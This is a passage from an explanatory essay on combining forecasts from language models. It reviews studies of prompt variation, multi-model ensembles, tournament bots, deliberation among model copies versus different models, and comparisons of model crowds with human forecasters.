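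The prompt study didn't average forecasts across prompts, but its results allow a rough estimate of the gain from doing so. The effects of the 37 modifications average almost exactly zero, so a modified prompt picked at random was about as good as the plain request. Averaging the forecasts from many of these prompts should therefore beat the plain request by roughly the variance between prompts.

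We can work out that variance from the differences in scores. On the same question, the Brier scores of a modified prompt and the plain one typically differed by about 0.11. Near 50%, moving a forecast by 0.11 changes its score by about 0.11, so the forecasts also differed by about 0.11. Both prompts contribute to that difference, so the variance is half the square of 0.11, or about 0.006.

A gain of 0.006 would be slightly more than the 0.0042 that Bridgewater's system gained from ten runs of o3. But the prompt study did not include repeated runs of the plain request at an ordinary temperature, which might have produced much of the same variation. A few bad prompts could also cancel the gain. If two out of ten were as harmful as the Bayesian one, they would raise the members' average score by 0.006. Averaging would recover some of that loss, but only to the extent that the bad prompts' errors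 differed from the others'.

### Two early systems that mixed prompts

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combined six forecasts for each question. Three came from GPT-4, using the best three of 15 handwritten prompts, which scored 0.167, 0.170 and 0.174 on a set of validation questions. The other three came from repeated runs of a second version of GPT-4, which the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of forecasts that beat the human crowd. All six used the same news summaries.

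The researchers combined the forecasts with an unusual trimmed mean, which halves the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and spreads the difference among the others. On the validation questions, the six forecasts scored 0.1676 on average and 0.1649 when combined, an improvement of 0.0027. The combined forecast was only about 0.002 better than the best single prompt. Asking GPT-4 to read all six arguments and combine them gave 0.1691, worse than the 0.1676 average for the separate forecasts.

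An ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, gave these scores on a separate set of 914 questions:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 only | 0.182 |
| Original GPT-4 only | 0.186 |
| Original GPT-4 only, without news | 0.206 |

None of these versions removes only the variety of prompts, so the ablation can't show how much that variety helped. News improved the score by 0.020, about seven times the gain from combining the forecasts on the validation questions. Without news or fine-tuning, the system was hardly better than a simple prompt to the same model, which scored 0.208, so choosing prompts carefully had apparently helped very little by itself.

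Karger and colleagues built a more varied ensemble for ForecastBench in 2024. They gave three prompts written by superforecasters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, producing nine forecasts per question. The combined score of all nine doesn't show whether a gain comes from the different prompts or the different models. To find out, the researchers would also have had to score the three prompts combined within each model, the three models combined under each prompt, and three repeated runs of one prompt with one model.

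It isn't clear that combining the models' forecasts helped much. On an older set of questions that Karger and colleagues used to choose the models, the three scored 0.178, 0.207 and 0.214 individually. Their combined forecasts scored between 0.194 and 0.197, depending on the method, which is a little better than their average of 0.200 but clearly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.178. In the main results, none of the nine-forecast ensembles ranked among the 50 best entries on the questions that people also answered, although single prompts to each of the three models did.

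These models are now well out of date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.117 on ForecastBench after an adjustment for question difficulty, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. That 0.015 improvement is more than five times what Halawi and colleagues gained by combining six forecasts.

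Developers still use varied perspectives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the developer Torchcast that gathers evidence and generates several "forecasting perspectives" before it gives a final probability. The system uses both commercial models and ones that Torchcast trained, so here too we can't tell from the score how much of the effect comes from varied perspectives and how much from different models.

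### Giving runs different evidence

News improved the forecasts much more than prompts did, so varying the articles each run reads may help an ensemble more than varying the prompt. Halawi and colleagues varied both, but only to produce training data. For each training question, they retrieved two sets of articles and tried four prompts on each set with two models, which gave 16 forecasts. They kept the forecasts that beat the human crowd and discarded the rest. They never averaged the 16, so this doesn't show whether varying the articles makes a better ensemble.

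Dividing a fixed amount of evidence between runs can make the average forecast less accurate. In the earlier example of two independent pieces of evidence, two runs that each read one piece give an average of 0.70, while one run that reads both should answer about 0.84. If 0.84 is the right probability, splitting the evidence worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.02, unless someone extremizes the average by the right amount.

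Halawi and colleagues' tuning results also suggest that runs shouldn't be given too little to read. The researchers tested 5 to 30 article summaries per run, and 15 worked best, with 20 about as good. Dividing 15 summaries among three runs would leave each with only five.

Splitting could still help when there is more material than one run can use well, or when one misleading article tends to dominate the reasoning. If only one run in five reads the false rumour about Discord's bankers, the other four forecasts are unaffected. Separate searches, like those Chai and colleagues assigned, are more promising than dividing up a fixed set of articles, because together the runs may find more evidence than any one would.

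### Using different wordings as a check

Varying the prompt can be worthwhile even if the average hardly improves, because it shows how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording. Xu and colleagues list sensitivity to small input changes among the negative findings about forecasting systems. Repeating a single prompt can't reveal this sensitivity.

Suppose someone asks about Discord's IPO in five different wordings, with four runs of each, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.04. The average for each wording should vary by only about 0.02 through chance. If four of the wordings average close to 0.15 but "Could Discord realistically announce an IPO by July?" averages 0.30, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The reasoning might show that the model answered whether an announcement was possible rather than how likely it was. In that case, dropping those four runs would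 be better than including them in the average.

If different wordings produce very different forecasts, that is a good reason to distrust them, but close agreement is only weak evidence that they're right, because all the wordings go to the same model. The same is true of personas. If a simulated optimist and a simulated skeptic give the same forecast, the roles may have had little effect, as in the ECB experiment.

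Reversing the question in half the runs can cancel some errors. A user can ask half the runs for the probability that Discord will announce an IPO, ask the other half for the probability that it won't, and subtract the second group's answers from 1. If the model leans towards "yes" by 0.05 whatever the question, the first group's forecasts will be 0.05 too high and the second group's will be 0.05 too low after the subtraction, so these errors cancel in the average. But if the model underestimates how often companies like Discord go public, both groups' forecasts will be too low, and reversing the question won't help.

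## Five forecasts from one model or from several

Someone who has a budget of five forecasts per question can run one model five times or divide the runs among several models. In June 2026, Aitchison and colleagues at the London forecasting company Mantic looked for the best division. They ran each of five models three times on each of 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's AI tournament for the second quarter of 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had fine-tuned for forecasting. All five are older than the models in use in December 2026.

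Mantic described the fine-tuning in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026. Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 past questions, rewarding it more for better Brier scores. This raised the model's score on the test questions from 38.6 to 45.8 points, slightly above the best of the other models.

### Scoring accuracy and disagreement

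These are baseline points, the Metaculus version of log loss. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, the score is:

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Someone who assigned a probability of 0.69 to the actual outcome every time would score about 46, close to the fine-tuned model's score. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes" in the previous quarter, scores 22.3. Because Mantic keeps combined forecasts between 0.05 and 0.95, a team can gain at most 93 points on a question but lose as many as 332.

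To measure how much two models disagree, Aitchison and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two forecasts a and b with mean m, it is:

½ KL(a, m) + ½ KL(b, m), where KL(a, m) = a ln(a/m) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−m))

KL(a, m) is the expected extra log loss from forecasting m when the true probability is a. Two identical forecasts have a divergence of zero. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.30 have a divergence of 0.032, while 0.50 and 0.70 have a divergence of 0.021, because the same gap matters more near 0 or 1. The researchers averaged the divergence over all the questions for each pair of models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model were further from it.

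The divergence doesn't depend on the outcomes, so it measures how far apart the forecasts are, not how correlated their errors are. A model's forecasts could be far from Gemini's because they were worse, but the five models' individual scores were within a few points of each other. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, disagreement between equally good models is a reasonable sign that combining them will help.

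### The best team of five

The best combination had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. To find out how much each model in it mattered, the researchers removed that model from the pool, searched for the best combination without it and compared the scores.

| Model removed | Loss in baseline points |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
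| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, so either could take the other's place, but dropping both might still make the combined forecast less accurate.

A team of only models that anyone could rent came within 0.6 points of the best team, which included a fine-tuned model. This is good news for people who can't train their own.

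The researchers also mixed three models at a time, varying their weights in steps of five percentage points. Mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points. The best weights were 56% for the fine-tuned model, 26% for Gemini and 18% for GPT-5. When Grok 4 replaced GPT-5, the fine-tuned model again got about half the weight.

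These results allow a rough estimate of the best team's advantage over a single model. The best three-model mixture is close to a team with three forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini and GPT-5. The best team beat every team without Grok 4, including this one, by at least 1.7 points. Adding that to the mixture's 2.7-point lead over the better of Gemini and GPT-5 puts the best team a little over 4 points above that single model. This is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 0.68 to 0.70 on every question. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b produced a larger gain of 7.2 points.

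### Could one model have won?

Aitchison and colleagues write that the best division of the budget "never concentrates all samples on a single model". For a budget of five forecasts, their search couldn't have found anything else, because they had only three runs of each model and so allowed no model more than three of the five forecasts. This limit excluded 25 of the 126 ways to divide five forecasts among five models. Five of those 25 use a single model, and the other 20 take four forecasts from one model and one from another.

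The mixing experiments are fairer because they include each model by itself. In both three-model mixtures, the best weights gave every model a substantial share, and no single model did as well as the mixture. But each single-model forecast was the average of three runs, and averaging five might have done slightly better.

We can estimate how much better a single model would do with five runs than with three. Small run-to-run variation around a forecast p lowers the score by roughly 72 × s² / (p(1−p)) baseline points, where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s is 0.04, as it was for GPT-5.4 in the Polymarket test, and a typical forecast is 0.15, the loss is about 0.9 points for a single run, 0.3 for an average of three and 0.2 for an average of five. The two extra runs would add only about 0.1 points. If s were 0.08, they would add about 0.5, still far less than 2.7. So the missing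 one-model teams probably wouldn't have won, though the search itself doesn't show this.

The same calculation makes the gain from mixing GPT-5 and Gemini look even smaller. The mixture used three runs from each model, twice as many as either model had alone. With s at 0.04, the extra runs would account for about 0.15 of the 0.6 points. For two models this similar, adding the second helps only a little more than running the first more times.

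A more serious problem is that Mantic used the same 113 questions to choose the best of 101 teams and to score it. That team was probably a little lucky, and its lead would probably shrink on new questions. Grok 4's advantage of 1.7 points per question adds up to about 190 points over the whole test, and a few questions could account for it. Suppose four team members give an event a probability of 0.10, Grok 4 gives it 0.60, and the event happens. Using Grok 4 instead of a fifth forecast of 0.10 raises the average from 0.10 to 0.20 and gains 100 points, so two such questions would explain the whole advantage.

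The researchers give no confidence intervals. They consider the order of the models' contributions robust and the exact numbers approximate. But if a few questions can produce the 1.7 points, a new set of questions could also change the order.

The test may also favor the fine-tuned model. Its training questions covered August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions resolved between May and July 2025. The two sets shared no questions, but the training may still have taught the model something about how 2025 turned out. The research given to the models may also have revealed some answers. Mantic aimed to collect only what was available at the time of the forecast, but describes the actual cutoff as each question's resolution date, which could let in reports that the event had already happened. All the models read the same research, so such leaks would make them agree more and make mixing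 them look less useful.

The shared research also limits the result. If each run had searched separately, repeated runs and different models might both have disagreed more, and the best way to divide five forecasts among models could have been different. The study doesn't account for price either, so it doesn't show whether one run of an expensive model is worth three of a cheap one.

### Other tests of mixing models

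Peng and colleagues used far more questions and learned the weights on separate data. They divided 70 forecasters on ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared subquestions. In each group they set aside the most accurate forecaster and combined pairs of the others. In 11 groups, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the most accurate forecaster, and in all 16 the best pair came within 5% of that forecaster's Brier score. With about 70 pairs per group, luck probably helped the best pairs here too. The learned weights could also make forecasts more or less extreme, but a control experiment suggested that correcting individual forecasters in this way doesn't generally explain the gains.

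Using more models didn't consistently help in that study. It also leaves open whether the fifth forecast should come from the same model or another one, because the researchers compared pairs of models with the best individual model, not with an average of that model's repeated runs.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) provides a counterexample. In a tournament, 20 language models and a number of people predicted the prospects of new ventures before the results were known. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, beating every combination, including one of the three best models and one of all 20. This is consistent with the theory, under which an average is guaranteed only to beat its typical member. A user wouldn't have known beforehand that Gemini 2.5 Pro would win. But if one model is reliably much better than the rest, mixing in the others can easily make the forecast worse.

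### What winning tournament bots combined

In the tournament that supplied Mantic's questions, 54 developers entered forecasting bots, and Metaculus entered 42 of its own. The winning bot, by Panshul42, made five final forecasts per question, two with Claude Sonnet 3.7 (later Sonnet 4), two with o4-mini and one with o3. A Metaculus bot came second. It collected news once, ran o3 five times with one simple prompt and combined the answers. The winner scored 5,899 points and the Metaculus bot 5,131, a difference that could be due to chance. In the previous quarter, a Metaculus bot built the same way with o1 had come first.

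The two bots each made five forecasts, Panshul42's with three models and the other with one. But Panshul42's bot also did much more research, which could explain its small lead. It used six or seven steps of searching and reading to write separate reports on how often similar events had happened and on the particulars of the case.

The Metaculus bots are more informative about the choice of model, because they all used the same prompt and most used the same news service. The GPT-4o bot also combined five runs but finished 82nd out of 96, so combining runs did not make up for using an outdated model.

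Metaculus then surveyed the prize winners and received 19 completed responses. Bots that took a mean or median of several forecasts scored 1,799 points more on average than bots that didn't (95% confidence interval 1,017 to 2,582). For comparison, Panshul42 scored 6,256 on this measure, which adjusts for the number of questions answered. Of the practices Metaculus compared, only testing the bot on extra questions came with a larger difference, at 2,216 points.

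The 1,799-point difference is large, but it doesn't compare the nine developers who used one model for their final forecasts with the ten who combined several. One respondent had compared a single run of o1 with five runs of the cheaper o4-mini, using the same prompts, and preferred the five runs. The respondent thought one run of o1 was as good as two or three of o4-mini.

By spring 2026 the simple recipe was less competitive. Metaculus reports that its best bot, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th in a tournament with 173 bots. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes in parallel and combined multiple runs. Nostreambot, which came 11th, used the median forecast of leading models from several companies. Its developer included Grok because Grok's forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models, the same reason Mantic gives for Grok's value.

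Single-model ensembles had not necessarily stopped working. Nine of the ten best-placed developers outside Metaculus who answered its survey used GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one in the best Metaculus bot. The software around the models had also improved. After the previous tournament, in autumn 2025, grace_mclain (2026) concluded in *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* that such software makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model.

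The spring survey found no sign of the large benefit from averaging that had appeared a year earlier. Metaculus compared the practices of about 40 bots with their average scores:

| Practice | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 |
| More model calls per question | +0.20 |
| Combining more than one model | −0.10 |
| Averaging several forecasts | −0.19 |
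| Extremizing | −0.30 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant after a correction for testing 33 practices. With so few bots, the correlation of −0.10 for combining models is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to +0.2, so combining models could still help moderately.

### Why the bot comparisons are not experiments

Developers chose these practices themselves, so other differences between them could distort the comparison. A developer who pays for several models may also pay for better searches or spend longer fixing mistakes, which would make mixing look better than it is. Another might add models because the first one is doing badly, which would make mixing look worse. The survey also doesn't distinguish careful ensembles from careless ones. We therefore can't infer from the 1,799 points in 2025 or the negative correlations in 2026 what would happen if a particular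 developer started averaging.

Prize winners were also much more likely to respond, because Metaculus required them to complete the survey to receive a prize. They made up 62% of the spring respondents in the analysis, but only 28% of participating bot owners. A developer who won without averaging probably did something else well, so the benefit of averaging can be hard to detect in a survey of mostly winners.

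A proper test would keep the research and prompt fixed, collect five runs from each of five models, and score the different averages on the same questions. The Metaculus bots already come close to this. If Metaculus kept their individual runs, it could compare five runs of one model with one run from each of five models, choosing the models by their record on earlier questions.

The closest test so far is in Metaculus's spring 2026 report, which compared whole bots. Metaculus ranked the bots on one set of questions, then formed teams from the top two, the top three and so on, using each team's median forecast. It scored the teams against a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions, so that no team was scored on the questions used to choose it. The top bot alone scored −4.51, where zero would mean a tie with the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and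 larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

For yes/no questions, that improvement of about 2.5 points is equivalent to 3.6 baseline points, close to the estimate of just over 4 for Mantic's best team. Many of these bots already averaged several of their own runs, so the gain probably comes mostly from differences in models, research and prompts. But the scores are noisy, and Metaculus couldn't determine which team size between one and ten was best.

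## Discussion among three copies and among three different models

The bots in Metaculus's teams never read each other's forecasts. An alternative is to let the members of a group exchange reasons and forecast again before combining the results. Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share, but discussion might, if one run's reasons include something the others missed. In a discussion, unlike in a supervisor's review, every member revises its own forecast.

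This might not work for copies, meaning separate runs of one model. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) compared groups of three copies with groups of three different models on 202 yes/no questions from the same Metaculus tournament as Mantic's. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than those in use in December 2026.

### Before and after one exchange

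Each model first made a forecast and wrote its reasons. It then received the other two members' reasons and probabilities, with instructions to review them critically and change its forecast only if that seemed warranted. The group's forecast, both before and after this exchange, was the median of its members' three forecasts.

The models couldn't search. Gemini 2.5 Pro had summarized comments from the Metaculus website into three pieces of information per question. With shared information, every member received all three pieces. With divided information, each member received one, and the others could learn about it only from that member's written reasons.

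| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Discussion improved the forecasts of different models by about 0.02, or 4%, equivalent to about 2.9 baseline points. Only the result with shared information was statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold usual for four tests. Brier scores show the same pattern. They improved significantly, by 0.009, for different models with shared information and did not improve for copies.

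The copies' results don't rule out a benefit from discussion. With shared information, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.007 to +0.047, so a gain as large as 0.02 is unlikely. With divided information, it runs from about −0.035 to +0.051, so a gain of that size remains plausible.

Schneider and Schramm tested groups of copies and groups of different models separately, but a significant change in one kind of group and not in the other doesn't show that the two changes differ. By a rough calculation from their published figures, the changes differ by about 2.5 standard errors when all the models in a group had the same information, and by about 1.1 when the information was divided among them. This is fairly good evidence that different models gained more than copies when information was shared, but little evidence either way when it was divided.

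Most of the copies' decline came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose log loss rose by 0.052 with shared information and 0.047 with divided information. Without the Gemini groups, the average changes for copies would have been +0.004 and −0.012. No single model's change was significant, and each model's groups answered only 67 or 68 questions, so the decline could be specific to Gemini or to a few questions.

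A smaller test on 100 Polymarket questions also found no benefit from discussion among copies. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with access to past market prices but not to web search. The mean of their independent forecasts had a Brier score of 0.159. Letting the copies criticize each other and revise gave 0.170 and cost more than twice as much. Making them continue until they nearly agreed or had completed three rounds gave 0.181. None of these differences was significant in a paired test, and the researchers estimate that confirming one as small as 0.011 would take roughly 2,000 questions.

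### The gap before anyone spoke

In Schneider and Schramm's experiment, the groups of different models did better than the groups of copies even before discussion. Their medians scored 0.501 with shared information and 0.475 with divided information, compared with 0.525 and 0.517 for copies (lower is better). These gaps of 0.024 and 0.042 are larger than the improvements from discussion, which suggests that choosing different models may have helped at least as much as discussion did.

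The paper doesn't test this contrast, and its published figures aren't enough for a reader to test it. If the two kinds of group typically differed by 0.3 in log loss on a question, chance alone would typically move the average gap by about 0.02, and the gap with shared information would be unremarkable.

The paper is also inconsistent about which copies answered which questions. One passage describes three copy groups per question, one for each model, making 606 groups. Another describes only one copy group per question, with the model rotating from question to question, making 202. The reported test statistics and the breakdown by model fit 202. With 606 groups, the same average change and spread would have made the copies' decline of 0.020 look statistically significant.

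If there were 202 groups, each model's copies answered a different third of the questions, while the mixed groups answered all of them. With shared information, Claude's copies scored 0.437 before discussion, better than the mixed groups' 0.501, but they may have had easier questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether a user should replace three runs of Claude with one run of each model.

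### Counting disks and reviewing papers

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) used smaller models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. After answering alone, three models entered a simulated chat room and tried to agree on an answer within ten rounds. The researchers asked for messages of about seven words, the average length in similar experiments with people.

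In one study, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar in each of 14 photographs. The true counts ranged from 38 to 589. For groups of three different models, the mean of the first estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the answer the group agreed on by about 2.5. In another study, the models rated papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the researchers compared the ratings with the conference's decisions.

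The table compares each group's agreed answer with the mean of its members' first answers. The effect size is the absolute value of the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Group | Jar: effect size | Jar: p-value | Papers: effect size | Papers: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| Three copies of GPT | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
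| Three copies of Gemini | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| One of each | 0.48 | 0.0003 | 0.26 | 0.023 |

Only the mixed groups improved significantly. For the jar, the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The copies' results were 4 to 6 times as likely if discussion had no effect as they were under the researchers' assumptions about an effect. This is moderate evidence that copies gain nothing from discussion, which the lack of a significant improvement would not show by itself.

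Each row is based on 56 groups for the jar and 120 for the papers, but the groups judged only 14 different photographs and 20 different papers, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If discussion happens to help on one unusual photograph, it may help several groups at once, and the tests treat those groups as separate evidence.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also had the models forecast the 2026 football World Cup. Discussion among different models made the combined forecast more accurate for 31 of 44 group winners and knockout matches. This result supports discussion in mixed groups, but we can't tell from it whether copies would have gained less, because the experiment included no groups of copies. Evidence on forecasts by copies comes from other experiments, such as Schneider and Schramm's.

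### Why a copy may have little to add

An argument is useful when its reader would probably not have thought of it. Suppose three copies read the same articles about Discord. One says that few companies announce an IPO in any given quarter and answers 0.12, and another gives the same reason and answers 0.15. Neither has told the other anything new. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports this pattern in a different task, judging whether evidence supports a statement. Copies with the same evidence added little in the second round and mostly adjusted their earlier judgments.

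Agreement among copies may make a model too confident if it takes two similar forecasts as independent confirmation. Schneider and Schramm's prompt told each model that it was in discussion with "two other expert forecasters", without mentioning that these might be copies. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.80, three copies are equivalent to only 1.15 independent forecasters. The experiments did not test whether telling the models they were talking to copies would help.

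*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) makes this argument mathematically. It represents a model's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. When the model reads another's answer, it adds one to that answer's count. Suppose the counts total 10, with 6 for the right answer, and the model reads five answers from copies with the same belief. On average, three of them will be right, which brings the right answer's count to 9 out of 15, still 60%. A particular discussion may move the belief either way, but the expected belief stays the same however many rounds there are. Discussion would therefore leave the shared error in the copies' forecasts unchanged.

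In their experiments, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% accuracy on seven benchmarks when they voted without discussion, and at best 73.8% when they discussed first. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. Both models were small even by 2025 standards, and the benchmarks didn't include forecasting.

The theorem's weakness is that it depends only on counts of answers, so a brilliant argument for an answer has the same effect as a poor one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a rival theorem, under which discussion can beat voting if one response points strongly to the right answer. The difference between the theorems comes down to whether models recognize a better argument when they read one.

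A model sometimes changes its forecast after reading another's argument, even when the argument comes from a copy of itself. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, asked three copies of GPT-5.4-mini whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "Nervous" during a television appearance. Two copies gave probabilities of 0.68 and 0.72 because an interview transcript showed that Carpenter had used the word recently. The third gave 0.22, reasoning that any particular word is unlikely in a short appearance. After reading this argument, the other two copies lowered theirs to 0.28 and 0.24. Carpenter did not say the word during the appearance.

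Li and colleagues credit their method, which gives about half of the documents to every copy and divides the rest among them. But two copies cited the transcript before the discussion, so it must have been a shared document that the third copy also had. The useful disagreement may have been ordinary variation between runs. In a separate test where every copy had all the documents, the group settled on 0.68.

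Across 250 Polymarket questions, copies that had the same documents and exchanged both reasons and probabilities scored 0.1815, slightly worse than the 0.1782 from always forecasting the share of questions that resolved "yes". Their disagreement shrank by about three quarters in one round. Copies that had the documents divided among them, and exchanged reasons and the documents they cited but no probabilities, scored 0.1647.

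Hiding the probabilities alone produced nearly all of that improvement. Copies with the same documents scored 0.1649 when they exchanged only reasons. On 231 questions from FutureX, however, dividing the documents still helped; the score was 0.2212, against 0.2426. Discussion itself contributed less. On the Polymarket questions, copies with divided documents scored 0.1698 without discussion and 0.1647 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Copies may therefore gain a little from exchanging reasons when they have read different documents, especially if they can't copy each other's numbers.

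The information that Schneider and Schramm divided among the models seems to have been of little use, though it should have provided a similar opportunity. Models that received one piece or all three did not forecast significantly better than models that received none. For a question about whether weekly US jobless claims would exceed 220,000, one piece gave the latest figure, 247,000, while another mostly listed the states with the largest changes, which would hardly improve a forecast. The copies also couldn't search for better information, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each copy did its own research.

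### Other explanations for the mixed groups' gains

Different models may gain from discussion because some are better than others. Suppose a jar holds 200 disks and three models guess 190, 100 and 70. Their mean is 120. If discussion moves the group's answer towards the best guess, to 160, the answer improves without any model adding a new idea. Three copies of the best model might guess 185, 190 and 195, which leaves little to gain from discussion.

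Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Gemini's independent estimates, averaged without discussion, were more accurate than the mixed groups' agreed answers for the jar, and Claude's ratings were more accurate for the papers. Gemini was also more accurate than the discussing groups about the World Cup. The researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which model would be most accurate, which is a fair argument for a mixed group. But a weighted average that favored the models with the best record on similar questions might have worked as well as discussion, and neither study tried one.

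Weaker members can lower a mixed group's accuracy even when the models discuss their answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the best team of copies in six of eight comparisons. On hard mathematics problems, a team of Qwen and Llama models was right 33.7% of the time after discussion, compared with 58.8% for Qwen alone.

The models may also respond more to each other's numbers than to each other's reasons. In the jar study, different models improved when they saw only the others' estimates, though a full discussion improved them further. Schneider and Schramm always showed reasons and probabilities together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Reading two similar forecasts could also lead a model to move further from 50%, and a formula for extremizing might do that without a discussion. Comparing the discussed forecasts with extremized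 versions of the original medians would test this.

Discussion also takes twice as many model calls, but extra runs probably wouldn't have matched its effect on the mixed groups. With the run-to-run variation assumed for Mantic's models, averaging six independent runs instead of three would lower log loss by only 0.001 to 0.004, compared with 0.02 for discussion in those groups.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found little sign that different models persuade each other more often than copies do on 50 opinion questions. In two-member discussions, copies changed their answer in 4.1% of turns and models from different companies in 4.8%. In every kind of group, more than 90% of final answers matched the original ones. These questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the few changes were improvements. In forecasting, different models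 could change their answers no more often than copies and still gain more from discussion, if their changes were more often in the right direction.

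## Crowds of models against crowds of people

A group of models can be more accurate than its members and still be less accurate than a group of people. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) made one of the first direct comparisons in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They gave 31 yes/no questions to twelve models, all now long out of date. The questions came from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, and covered subjects such as the war in Gaza, the Booker Prize and the price of Bitcoin.

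### Twelve models and 925 people

The researchers asked each model every question three times, starting within 48 hours of the question's opening. They then took the median of all the answers to each question, without first averaging each model's runs. A complete set would have been 36 forecasts per question, or 1,116 in total, but the researchers collected 1,007 because some models refused to answer or stopped working. A model with missing answers therefore had less influence on the median.

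The human forecast was the median that Metaculus published at about the same time. The 925 people were everyone who forecast at least one question in the tournament, so the median on any one question probably came from fewer. The table gives some of the scores, with each model scored on the median of its three runs.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 with Bing search | 0.16 |
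| Bard | 0.19 |
| Human median | 0.19 |
| Median of all the models' runs | 0.20 |
| Average score of the twelve models | 0.23 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 |
| Coral, the least accurate model | 0.38 |

The models' median was significantly more accurate than always forecasting 50% (p = 0.026) and not significantly different in accuracy from the human median (p = 0.85). It also beat the typical model. But GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, so three runs of one model did better than up to 36 runs of twelve models. GPT-4's lead over most of the others was not statistically significant, but it was already known as a leading model, so a forecaster would not have needed much luck to choose it in advance. The paper doesn't compare single runs with the median of three, so it can't show how much the repetition helped.

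The models leaned towards "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. The evidence for this bias is weaker than it appears from the paper's test statistic of 86.2, which comes from comparing the average of 57.35 with 0.5 instead of 50. Comparing it with 50 gives about 11, which is still highly significant, but this test treats 1,007 forecasts on 31 questions as independent. An average above 50% would also be reasonable if the events were likely. If each event had a 57% chance, 14 or fewer would happen about 12% of the time.

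Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that taking the median counteracted the models' bias towards "yes". A median can offset a strong bias in a few models, but it can't remove one that most of them share. In the researchers' calibration analysis, the combined forecast still predicted events more often than they happened.

### How close is "equivalent"?

Failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't show that they are equally accurate, especially with 31 questions. The researchers therefore added an equivalence test, which they had not planned in advance, to check whether they could rule out a difference of 0.081 or more in Brier score in either direction. They could (p = 0.017 and p = 0.040), and they concluded that the two crowds were equally accurate within those bounds.

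In September 2024, FutureSearch objected that equivalence bounds of 0.081 are far too wide. Forecasting 50% on every question would count as equivalent to the human median, because its score is only 0.06 worse than the median's 0.19. The combined forecasts of superforecasters and of ordinary tournament participants would also count as equivalent to each other, although FutureSearch puts their scores at 0.146 and 0.195. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declared this conflict of interest.

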